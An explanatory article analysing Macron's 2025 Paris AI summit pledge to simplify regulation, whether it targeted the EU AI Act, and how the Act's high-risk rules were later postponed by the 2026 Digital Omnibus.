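# Macron's 2025 Paris summit pledge to "simplify" and "resynchronise", and the EU AI Act

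## What Macron said in Paris, and what the AI Act required at the time

On 10 February 2025, French President Emmanuel Macron closed the first day of an international summit on artificial intelligence in Paris with a speech to investors, company founders and government ministers. Reuters, in a report reprinted by the Gulf Times, quoted him as saying "We will simplify" and "It's very clear we have to resynchronise with the rest of the world." It described the speech as a promise that Europe would cut back on regulation so that AI could flourish there. It also noted that European lawmakers had approved the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024.

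Many commentators linked Macron's pledge to the AI Act. *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), an analysis by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council think tank, quotes the pledge directly after describing the Act, to support the claim that EU leaders now cared more about competition than safety. Whether that link holds depends partly on the rest of Macron's sentence, which most reports cut, and partly on what the Act already required in February 2025.

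### The summit

France hosted the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais on 10 and 11 February, with India as co-chair. The French Foreign Ministry, in *AI Action Summit* (2025), presented it as the successor to meetings at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. Those had concentrated on safety and on "existential risks", meaning possible threats from AI to humanity's survival. Context's *AI summit* (2025), an article from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news service, reported that Paris concentrated on expansion and innovation. The French organisers chose AI in public services, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance as the five themes, with no separate theme for safety.

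Donald Trump had returned to the White House three weeks before the summit and scrapped the previous administration's AI safeguards. On the summit's opening morning, the Malay Mail (2025) reported that eagerness to rein in AI had waned since the British and Korean meetings, and that EU policymakers faced growing pressure to take a lighter approach.

The first day of the summit was a forum for companies, researchers, civil society and artists, and Macron gave his speech at the end of it. Heads of state and government met on the second day. Their meeting ended with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which China and India signed but the United States and Britain did not.

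Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI over the coming years, which he described as private money, French and foreign. Mind the Product's *French AI summit signals shift from cooperation to competition* (2025) lists backers including the Canadian investment firm Brookfield, with €20 billion, and the United Arab Emirates, with up to €50 billion. The UAE is a state, so "private" describes its share less well. Trump had announced $500 billion of private AI investment in the United States the month before, and Macron told the audience that the French figure was comparable, given the size of France's market.

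### The AI Act that week

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in April 2021. The European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024). Most of its duties depend on what an AI system is for, and the Commission sorts systems into four levels of risk.

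At the top are practices that the Act bans. In February 2025 there were eight:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping the internet or CCTV footage indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
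- live biometric identification by police in public spaces

The next category is high-risk systems, which most of the later argument is about. A system can count as high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists such uses, including sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, examining visa applications and weighing evidence for the police. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a toy. Companies may sell high-risk systems, provided that they first assess and reduce the risks, use good-quality data, keep logs and technical documentation, tell the customer what the system can and cannot do, arrange for human oversight, and reach a high standard of accuracy and cybersecurity. DFRLab wrote that the Act "bans" certain high-risk uses, but that confuses high-risk uses with prohibited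 ones.

The next tier down carries transparency duties. A chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must carry a label. The Act places no obligations on other systems, such as spam filters and video games. The Commission says this last group includes the vast majority of AI systems now used in the EU.

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have rules separate from the four levels because one model can have many uses. Their providers must meet transparency requirements and respect copyright rules. If a model is capable enough or widely used enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risks", its provider must also assess and mitigate them.

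The legislators staggered all this over three years. The original dates are in Article 113, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces, and in an earlier version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Original date | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; supervisory bodies; most rules on penalties |
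| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including the high-risk uses in Annex III and the transparency duties |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk AI built into regulated products |

(An amendment of 2026 moved the two high-risk dates to December 2027 and August 2028.)

When Macron spoke, only the first row applied, and it had done so for eight days. The European Commission's *First rules of the Artificial Intelligence Act are now applicable* (2025) announced this on 3 February. Besides the bans, these rules introduced a definition of an AI system and a duty of "AI literacy", which requires companies that build or use AI to ensure that their staff understand it well enough. Guidelines on the bans followed on 4 February. They are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*.

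Even the bans had little force yet. *Recital 179* in the Act's preamble, as published in the European Commission's online edition, explains that legislators brought the bans forward because the risks were unacceptable and because an early date could affect other proceedings, such as civil cases. They expected the full effect only once governance and enforcement were in place. The provisions on penalties would not apply until August. The duties for high-risk systems, the heaviest in the Act short of a ban, were almost eighteen months away. No company yet had to carry out those duties, so a promise in February 2025 to lighten them could only have been about the future.

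### The speech

The *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), an official transcript published by the French government's public information service, begins in French. Macron said he wanted France and Europe to speed up, close the gap with their competitors, and adopt laws and measures to that end. He also promised to go on defending copyright, preserving human creativity and protecting children and teenagers. He then switched to English and spent most of the rest pitching France to investors. He said France trained 40,000 data scientists a year and would raise that to 100,000, and that it had found 35 sites for data centres. It had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before, and most of its power was nuclear, so investors needed only to "plug, baby, plug", his answer to Trump's "drill, baby, drill".

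Regulation comes up three times in the English part. Early on, Macron says he will return the next day, with the other leaders, to "how to have a smart regulation" and how to protect the public interest. Landi (2025), in *‘Long live AI’*, a report in *The Independent*, reported this as a statement that France and the EU would introduce smart regulation. In the transcript, Macron only names the topic and does not describe what such regulation would involve.

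The second mention comes near the end, where Macron says he wants to trigger "a European move" and to accelerate on two things, one of which is "more Europe". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, would announce a European AI strategy the next day, and Macron calls it an opportunity for Europe "to accelerate, to simplify our regulations", to strengthen the single market and to invest in computing capacity. He does not say which regulations he means, and the speech comes no closer than this to EU law on AI.

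Macron then makes the famous pledge, "Second, we will simplify," and says he will conclude on this issue. According to the transcript, he says that both France and Europe clearly "have to synchronize with the rest of the world". He lists the areas he has in mind as transition, "committing", authorization and clinical trials, and then adds, "I mean, in all the different sectors." His next sentence is "Our key issue is about timing." He says that more private and public money and new strategies will come, "but we are most of the time too slow", a complaint he had heard again from investors that day.

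Macron does not mention the AI Act, any of its articles, or high-risk systems in the speech. He may well have had the Act in mind, since "all the different sectors" is a broad phrase and he had just talked about simplifying "our regulations" as part of an AI strategy. But his examples were authorisations and clinical trials, and he criticised Europe for being slow.

### The versions side by side

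| Version | Before the main clause | Verb | After "the rest of the world" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official transcript | "As at a national and European scale" | "synchronize" | The list, ending in "all the different sectors" |
| Reuters, in the Gulf Times | Nothing | "resynchronise" | Quotation ends |
| Context | Nothing | "resynchronise" | Quotation ends |
| Silicon UK | "At the national and European scale" | "resynchronise" | Quotation ends |

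The last row comes from Silicon UK's *France, EU Promise Simplified Regulation For AI Growth*. *Macron Pitches Lighter Regulation to Fuel A.I. Boom in Europe* (2025) has the same longer wording, with the full stop in the same place. Computer Weekly has the short version.

The press may well be right about the verb and the official transcript wrong, though only a recording would settle it. The transcript says data centres "need tips", where Macron plainly meant chips, and that Europe must "depend the single market", where he must have said "deepen". A transcriber who made those mistakes could also have missed the prefix "re-". Several newspapers probably took the quotation from Reuters, but the longer version differs enough from the Reuters one to suggest that a second person took it down from the speech. But reporters also tidied Macron's English, and could have added the prefix themselves.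 Where the transcript has a friend "in the other part of the ocean", the papers have "on the other side". Macron also used "synchronize" without the prefix in an interview with CNN (2025) around the same time, when he spoke of synchronizing with the United States.

The prefix makes little difference. "Resynchronise" implies that Europe was once in step with the others and fell behind, which "synchronize" leaves open, but only the list specifies what Europe should bring into step. If the quotation stops at "the rest of the world", it can easily sound like a plan to match other countries' AI rules, or their lack of them. With the list included, the sentence is about how long approvals take, at least in the examples.

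The word "committing" in the list may be a slip for "permitting". "In terms of committing" makes little sense between "transition" and "authorization", while "permitting" sounds much the same, would fit well there, and would strengthen the impression that Macron was talking about permits. The other slips make this a fair guess, but he may have meant "committing", since a few sentences later he speaks of what happens "when we commit to a clear timeline".

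### The Notre-Dame approach

Macron's model for going faster was the rebuilding of Notre-Dame de Paris, which burned in April 2019 and reopened in December 2024. He summed up the method by saying, "You decide, you streamline all the procedures, somebody is in charge and you deliver."

Each part of that had a counterpart in the rebuilding of Notre-Dame. Parliament passed a special law in July 2019. According to an Assemblée nationale document, the bill set up a public body for this one project and let the government issue ordinances that adapted or set aside ordinary rules, including those on town planning and environmental protection. It also allowed an exception to the civil service age limit for the body's leaders. The new body started work on 1 December 2019. Macron put a general, Jean-Louis Georgelin, at its head, and the engineer Philippe Jost took over after Georgelin's accidental death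 in the summer of 2023 (The Art Newspaper, *Notre-Dame de Paris renaît de ses cendres*, 2024). Macron had promised a rebuilt cathedral within five years. *Notre Dame to reopen in December 2024* (Noce, 2023) reported that Georgelin's date for reopening the nave was five and a half years after the fire, with work on the whole site possibly lasting until 2028.

The Notre-Dame restoration owed its speed to good management, but it also had a legal power to depart from rules that bind other builders. It is hard to say how much that power mattered. The public body Rebâtir Notre-Dame de Paris described itself in its *Rapport d'activité 2022* as unusual in its mission but under ordinary law in its rules and statutes. Reuters nonetheless credited "special, simplified regulation" for the record time, and VOA's *France seeks AI boom, urges EU investment in the sector* (2025) credited both simplified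 regulations and keeping to timelines. *Macron says France will apply 'Notre Dame strategy' on AI* (Hallam, 2025), a report for the German broadcaster DW, quoted the lines about the timeline and the person in charge but left out regulation.

Data centres come first in Macron's list of what the approach would cover, and AFP, in a report carried by Firstpost, took the whole speech as a promise to cut red tape for AI infrastructure. A data centre needs land, a grid connection and building permits, and the AI Act governs none of these. The rest of the list is less clear. In the transcript, the approach applies "for authorization, to go to the market for AI and attractiveness". Reuters and Silicon UK printed "for authorisation to go to the market", without the comma, which makes the phrase about approving products for sale. Read that way, it comes closer to the AI Act than anything in the sentence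 about the rest of the world, since a company must meet the Act's high-risk duties before it puts a system on the market.

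## Retreat from the AI Act, or faster procedures: the two readings

The speech leaves open whether Macron had the AI Act in mind. His earlier attacks on the Act, an interview he gave four days before the speech, and the European Commission's actions that same week support reading the pledge as a retreat from the Act. The rest of the sentence containing the pledge supports reading it as a promise of faster procedures. Some remarks he made the next day also support this second reading, but less strongly than they seem to.

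### France's quarrel with the Act in 2023

In November 2023, while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the Act, France, Germany and Italy agreed on a joint paper about foundation models, which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Rinke's Reuters report, *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, quoted the three governments as supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and opposing "un-tested norms". According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, companies would choose whether to sign up to the codes, which would then bind them, and there would be no sanctions at first. ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023) reported that Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International, urged the three not to undermine the Act by "bowing to the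 tech industry's claims".

Macron took the same line, telling a start-up event that month that regulation must be "controlled, not punitive" and that the new law should cover the uses of AI, not the technologies, according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). Negotiators announced a deal on the Act on Saturday 9 December (Meyer, *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, 2023). Two days later Macron told an audience in Toulouse, "I think it's not a good idea and I say it in all honesty." Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* (2023) took this as a verdict on the whole law. According to Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder*, he argued that if Europe regulated faster and harder than its competitors, it would end up regulating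 things it no longer made or invented, and he was particularly worried about the rules on foundation models.

Given that record, Macron is unlikely to have forgotten the Act fourteen months later, when he spoke of simplifying "our regulations" as part of a European AI strategy. But France had campaigned only against the duties on models. In the joint paper, the three governments accepted that the Act should govern the application of AI, because they thought the risks lay there. The high-risk rules, which the EU later postponed, apply to those uses. France's position in 2023 therefore strongly suggests that Macron disliked part of the Act, but it is weak evidence that he wanted lighter duties for software that sorts job applicants or decides on loans.

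### "Killing some crazy regulations"

CNN's *Macron promises to 'fight for AI'* (2025) dates Macron's interview with Richard Quest at the Élysée Palace to Thursday 6 February 2025. Ataman and Quest's *Europe 'not in the AI race today,' French President Macron says* quotes him as saying, "We have to focus on killing some crazy regulations." He added that Europe needed simpler, more business-friendly rules and had to "synchronize with the United States".

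The interview is better evidence of a retreat than anything in the speech. In the speech, on 10 February, Macron illustrated "synchronize" with a list of approvals, but in the interview he was talking about rules and used Trump's United States as his comparison. He also promised announcements in February and March, with a roadmap of reforms to the rules for AI start-ups. The Act applies to start-ups, so it is hard to see how such a roadmap could have ignored it.

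Even so, Macron does not name the Act in CNN's report, and other laws would fit the description. Much of the interview was about money. He wanted to ease investment rules so that European savings would stop "leaking" to the United States, and he may have counted financial rules among the crazy ones. Given the interview, it is hard to believe that four days later he was thinking only of clinical trials and building permits, but the interview doesn't show which of the Act's duties, if any, he wanted to drop.

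### What the Commission promised in Paris

Macron cannot amend EU law on his own. The Commission has to propose a change, and the Parliament and the member states have to agree to it. The Commission's promises at the summit therefore matter at least as much as his.

In a Reuters interview on the day of the speech, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, agreed with industry that there was "too much overlapping regulation" and promised to cut red tape, according to Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*. Bortoletto (2025), in *Von der Leyen's "European way" to artificial intelligence*, reported her assurance that the EU would implement the AI Act in a "very innovation-friendly" manner. That assurance alone would not imply changing the Act's text, but Bortoletto added that the Commission meant to fulfil it through its coming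 "omnibus" packages, bills that amend several laws at once, and concluded that Brussels seemed to be aligning with Washington.

Von der Leyen went further the next day. In the Commission's text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she says that AI has to be safe and that the Act exists to give 450 million people one set of safety rules instead of 27 national ones. "And safety is in the interest of business," she adds. She then concedes that "we have to make it easier, we have to cut red tape".

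Von der Leyen's "make it easier" comes straight after her mention of the Act, so it most naturally means making the Act easier to comply with. Nobody else at the summit connected red tape and the AI Act so directly, and she led the institution that could propose amendments. But she made the promise while defending the law. Birchard (2025), in *How EU wants to change AI, big tech image amid US pressure*, a report for DW, noted as a sign of the new mood that von der Leyen said the words "rules" and "regulations" only once. In the published text, both words appear in the sentence that explains why Europe needs the Act.

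### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission's most concrete step that week was its plan to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, which was separate from the AI Act. It included the plan in its 2025 work programme, published on the evening of 11 February, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive*.

The Commission had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems. A court could have ordered a company to hand over technical documents if the claim was plausible. If the claimant proved the other elements of the case, the court could also have presumed that the company's fault caused the damage, unless the company showed otherwise. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains that this mattered because the AI Act is meant to prevent accidents but gives individuals few rights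 of their own when one happens.

The timing looked suspicious because, hours before the work programme came out, US Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that Europe was regulating too much. He also met von der Leyen in Paris. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament, linked the withdrawal to that meeting and asked the Commission for its documents. It did not answer his requests, and in July he said he was suing (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). The Commission confirmed the withdrawal at the end of that month.

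The European Commission's *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025) gives "No foreseeable agreement" as the official reason for withdrawing the proposed AI liability directive. Many other entries with that label add that a proposal is blocked or out of date, but the AI liability entry adds only that the Commission will consider another proposal or another approach. Virkkunen later gave a fuller reason, saying that member states would have applied the directive "in different ways".

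Still, officials cannot have drawn up the list in an afternoon, since it had 37 entries, including proposals on airport slots and lorry taxes. But they could have added a single entry late, and Wölken presumably hoped the documents would show that they had. Verfassungsblog accepted that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but judged that the directive's prospects were already poor before the summit. Kroet also found that the directive had made no significant progress since 2022.

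Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat who was steering the AI liability directive through Parliament, accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. But industry figures in ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* thought that shelving it could simplify a patchwork of AI rules.

The withdrawal supports the retreat reading in one respect, because it shows that the Commission was prepared to give up a planned protection for people harmed by AI. But the directive was only a proposal, and withdrawing it left every duty in the AI Act unchanged.

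### Who welcomed the shift, and who feared it

Technology companies had the most obvious reason to be pleased. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told the summit that Europe's productivity depended on using AI. DigitalEurope, an industry lobby group in Brussels, had already complained that complex rules kept European companies from growing and often pushed them into other markets. *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks* (Walt, 2025), a report for *Fortune*, describes similar complaints from investors and executives in Paris, who named the AI Act among the rules that held start-ups back, or at least made founders believe their growth had limits.

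Not everyone in the industry blamed regulation. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the Paris AI start-up PRISM Eval, told Walt that Europeans were good at research but lacked "capitalistic firepower". Clem Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, said the summit had reassured him because of the size of the French investments.

Mark Scott of DFRLab gave the bluntest verdict among analysts, writing that competition had become the "North Star" for lawmakers worldwide. He told GZERO Media that France paid "lip service to the need for some AI rules", but only in ways that helped French companies compete. This describes the mood of the summit well, but it is a less reliable account of Macron's pledge. Scott wrote that Europe would "simplify" its "regulatory approach", but "regulatory approach" is his phrase, not Macron's.

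Laura Caroli notes in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* that when Macron promised on 10 February to defend copyright, creativity and children, he did not mention fundamental rights, safety or trustworthiness. The Commission had built its AI policy on those three principles since 2020. Her observation is sharper than most because it rests on his own words, but it covers only one speech to investors. The next day Macron called for a "framework of trust" that would protect privacy and prevent the use of AI for "mass control", as Agence Europe reported in *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*.

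Other critics worried more about what the talk would lead to. Brian Chen, policy director of the American nonprofit Data & Society, feared pressure "from the US and elsewhere" to weaken the AI Act and its existing protections. Carla Hustedt of Germany's Mercator Foundation told DW that an "anti-regulation narrative" might stop Europe from taking implementation seriously. Both were making forecasts, and neither said that Macron had announced a change to the Act.

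### The case for faster procedures

On 10 February, Macron complained that Europe was too slow and gave authorisations and clinical trials as examples. A separate 2014 EU regulation covers clinical trials, and national and local authorities issue building permits for data centres. Europe could speed up all of these procedures without amending the AI Act.

The Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply in February 2025, so they cannot have caused the slowness that investors complained of to Macron that day. Companies do prepare for laws in advance, and some of the founders in Walt's report plainly dreaded this one, but the complaints about slow approvals were most likely about other laws.

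Supporters of this reading can also cite Vance's speech on the second day of the summit. He told leaders that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and warned that the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Duball noted in *Deregulation, competition take center stage at AI Action Summit* that Vance attacked two European laws by name: the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers privacy. Like Macron the day before, Vance did not mention the AI Act.

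Shortly afterwards Macron said, "We need these rules for AI to move forward." Oman Observer's *AI development 'needs rules', says Macron* (2025) called it an apparent rebuff to Vance. Taken on its own, the sentence sounds like a defence of European law and would count against the view that Macron had abandoned the AI Act the evening before.

A longer version in Agence Europe changes the meaning. It says that the international governance of AI must keep advancing and that this governance "will enable us to lay down the rules, because we need these rules". (Agence Europe appears to attribute the words to the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, but other reports attribute them to Macron.) "These rules" are therefore rules that countries had yet to write together. The Associated Press understood Macron in the same way. Its report in Dayton Daily News, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation'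 of AI at Paris summit*, has him saying that AI "needs rules" on a global scale. The remarks do separate Macron from Vance, who wanted as few rules as possible. But they do not defend the AI Act's duties or dates, and a politician could sincerely want both global rules and a lighter European law.

The summit statement is weaker evidence still, because a country could sign it while holding almost any view of the AI Act. France and the EU signed it along with 57 other countries and the African Union Commission. In the text released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories want AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and recognise that its benefits depend on trust and safety. But the statement is not binding and does not mention the AI Act. The United States and Britain declined to sign for different reasons. Caroli reports that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism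 and inclusivity, while a British spokesperson complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, urged countries not to sign because the text was too vague.

### What divides the two readings

The disagreement is partly about whether "simplify" covered the AI Act at all. It probably did, at least in general terms. Macron had attacked the Act before, he had promised reforms to the rules for AI start-ups that same week, and von der Leyen mentioned the Act and red tape close together. But a general wish to simplify is far from a plan to postpone the high-risk rules, and nobody quoted from the summit proposed such a delay. Macron did call for one in November 2025, but that is better evidence of his views by then than of what he meant in February. Duball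 judged at the time that a full reassessment of EU rules was "not yet on the table".

People also disagree about whether simplifying a law weakens it. Virkkunen was talking about overlap. If two laws require the same report, a company can write it once and nobody loses any protection. Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) relied on this distinction in *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and Tamkivi is a partner in a venture capital fund, but they agreed that bureaucracy holds back Europe's start-ups and that its AI rules are a separate matter. Hustedt feared that politicians would not keep the two apart. "Simplify" can mean removing a duplicate form or removing a safety check, and only the text of an amendment could show which one the Commission had in mind.

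Nothing Macron said in Paris in February 2025 departs very far from what he and his government had said the year before. GZERO Media dated France's turn towards business to late 2023, and the record from 2024 supports that. In a February 2024 speech, *Discours de Bruno Le Maire à l'occasion de l'ouverture du Hub IA*, the then finance minister Le Maire (2024) said that Europe had a habit of regulating before it innovated. That May, Macron told CNBC that the challenge was to "accelerate, innovate and invest" while "regulating at the appropriate scale", according to NBC Los Angeles. In the same interview, he defended Europe's strict privacy rules and insisted that American companies obey European law in Europe.

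The bigger change was in Brussels. In December 2023 the EU's competition chief publicly defended the Act against Macron's criticism (Slashdot, *EU Competition Chief Defends AI Act After Macron's Attack*, 2023). Fourteen months later, at Macron's summit, the Commission's president and its technology chief also promised to cut red tape. Mia Hoffman, a researcher at Georgetown University, told GZERO Media that the previous Commission had focused on oversight and regulation, while the new one seemed to follow "an entirely different strategy".

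## From the summit to the postponement of the high-risk rules

On 26 February 2025, two weeks after the Paris summit, the Commission presented its first omnibus package. It concerned companies' sustainability reporting duties rather than AI, but campaigners later borrowed part of it for the AI Act. The Commission proposed to postpone some of the duties immediately and take longer to rewrite them. Officials called the postponement "stop the clock".

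The Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on EU laws, gave its final approval on 14 April. According to the Council's *Timeline*, large companies that had not yet begun sustainability reporting got two more years, and the largest companies got an extra year before new due diligence duties applied. The Council later postponed rules on batteries and chemicals too.

The simplification drive also predated Macron's speech. In the Budapest declaration of November 2024, three months before Macron said "we will simplify", EU leaders asked the Commission to propose ways of cutting reporting requirements by at least 25%.

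### The first calls for a pause

Ten days after Macron's speech, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson told a technology event in Stockholm that Europe could become "some kind of a museum" if it did not catch up with American and Chinese growth. Newsio's *Europe risks becoming a 'museum' if it doesn't innovate in AI* (2025) presents his remark as a call to soften Europe's AI rules. A call to delay them came a few months later and was based on a more technical complaint.

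The AI Act sets out what a high-risk system must achieve but leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. If a company follows the standards, regulators presume that it complies. By mid-2025 the standards were badly late, and companies might have to prepare for August 2026 without them.

Poland, which then chaired meetings of the Council of the EU, proposed a solution in a Council note of 2 June 2025, *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025). Among many other ideas from "stakeholders", Polish officials suggested reusing the sustainability mechanism for technology laws whenever "compliance tools like standards are not available", and gave the AI Act as an example. They had held a round table on simplification in April with the Commission and 13 industry associations, including DigitalEurope and the American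 Chamber of Commerce. The note traces the simplification agenda to the Commission's political guidelines for 2024–2029, two Commission strategies and a meeting of EU leaders in March 2025, but does not mention Macron or the Paris summit.

When ministers met later that week, Virkkunen said that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". Czechia wanted a two-year delay for everything that did not yet apply. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, supported simplification but not deregulation, and said, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks." He used Macron's verb, probably by coincidence, to argue for the opposite of what many people had taken Macron to mean. *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, Andrews's report for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also quotes Kai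 Zenner, chief of staff to Axel Voss, who thought the Commission was "heavily divided". Zenner said that Voss and others had warned during the original negotiations that the Act's deadlines were too short for the technical standards.

In late June, Kristersson told the Swedish parliament that it was confusing for the Act to come into force without common standards, as Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* reported, and his office confirmed that he would raise a pause with other EU leaders in Brussels. Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025) described him as the first head of government to call for one. A few days later, dozens of start-ups and investors signed an open letter asking for a pause, as Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) reported. Kristersson was the politician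 they cited, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025).

### The letters of July 2025

On 3 July the heads of much larger companies made the same demand. Nearly 50 signed at first, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, and the published list has since grown to 58 names. They include the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and TotalEnergies, along with Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral.

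The signatories complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose AI models. The model rules were due to start within a month, and the Commission had not yet published the code of practice meant to help companies follow them. The companies also wanted the pause to allow time "for further simplification of the new rules".

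The letter came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of companies led by the investment firm General Catalyst. The coalition planned to launch publicly at Macron's summit, which is the most direct link between the summit and the campaign. The event gave the companies a reason to organise and a place to announce the coalition. But in the letter they cited von der Leyen's "stated commitment to regulatory simplification" and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, whose 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness had shaped the debate in Brussels. They did not cite Macron's pledge.

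The Commission refused the next day. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, and he also ruled out a pause or a grace period (transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025*, 2025). He said the Commission had to enforce the dates because they were in a law that the Parliament and the member states had adopted, but he noted that a simplification omnibus was coming later in the year. When a reporter said that the standards were not expected until summer 2026, only weeks before the high-risk rules would apply, Regnier answered that they "will be ready when they will be ready".

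Despite the refusal, Regnier did not rule out an amendment, which the Commission could propose even though it could not suspend the law by itself. He mentioned the Paris summit only to say that von der Leyen had promised there to make Europe an "AI continent" and that plans for large computing centres were advancing quickly.

On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine experts replied to the campaign in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). The signatories included Amnesty International, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the digital rights network EDRi. They argued that the EU should not use simplification to weaken its rules, least of all without "credible evidence" that it needed to. They also objected that industry was using late standards to argue for delay when, they said, it was mainly responsible for the lateness. They cited the sustainability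 package, which in their view had gone far beyond simplification.

### Berlin, and the Commission's proposal

The campaign continued after the refusal. Kristersson wrote to von der Leyen in July asking for a grace period, according to MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025). In October Denmark's digital minister called a pause legitimate because companies still lacked standards to comply with, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. Support had also been growing in Poland, Czechia and Germany since June, according to Stieffatre, in *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*.

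On 18 November 2025, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin that both governments supported a one-year delay of the high-risk rules (Brandstätter, 2025, *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime*). CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause* describes France as joining a call Germany had already made.

Other reports, including Collymore's *Macron and Merz are calling for a 12-month delay*, credit Macron with the announcement. According to heise online's *Sovereignty Summit*, Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, both welcomed a one-year postponement. A news story reposted as Healthy Living Guide's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025) cites a statement from Berlin requesting a 12-month delay for "parts of the EU's AI law". The German Federal Chancellery's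 *Starting signal for a more independent Europe* leaves out the request and quotes only Merz's complaint about "unnecessary regulation". These sources therefore document the joint position well, but not Macron's exact words.

Le Hénanff's reasoning resembled the reading of Macron's pledge as a retreat. In remarks reported by Euronews, she said that the Act created too many uncertainties, that the United States and China were leading the race, and that "we simply cannot afford to hinder our companies' ability to innovate". By November, a minister in Macron's government was using global competition to justify delaying the AI Act, a connection Macron had not made in his February speech.

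The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI the next day. Support from the EU's two largest economies at the Berlin summit presumably made the proposal easier to pass, but the summit cannot have prompted it, since a draft had already leaked. The member states agreed their position on 13 March 2026 and reached a deal with Parliament on 7 May. The regulation entered into force on 27 July (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

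### What the new law changed

The dates below come from the signed text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Rules | Original date | New date | Delay | Companies' request | Franco-German request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months | Two years | 12 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months | Two years | 12 months |
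| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None | Two years | None |

The postponement for software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers was four months longer than Paris and Berlin had asked for and eight months shorter than the companies wanted. The companies won no concessions on general-purpose models.

The original bans stayed in force, and the transparency duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned, with one exception. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the duty to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. The Council's timeline lists this as a three-month grace period, but the regulation sets it at four months, which matches the dates.

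Legislators also added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the rules if it sells a system for either purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A user breaks them only by using a system for either purpose.

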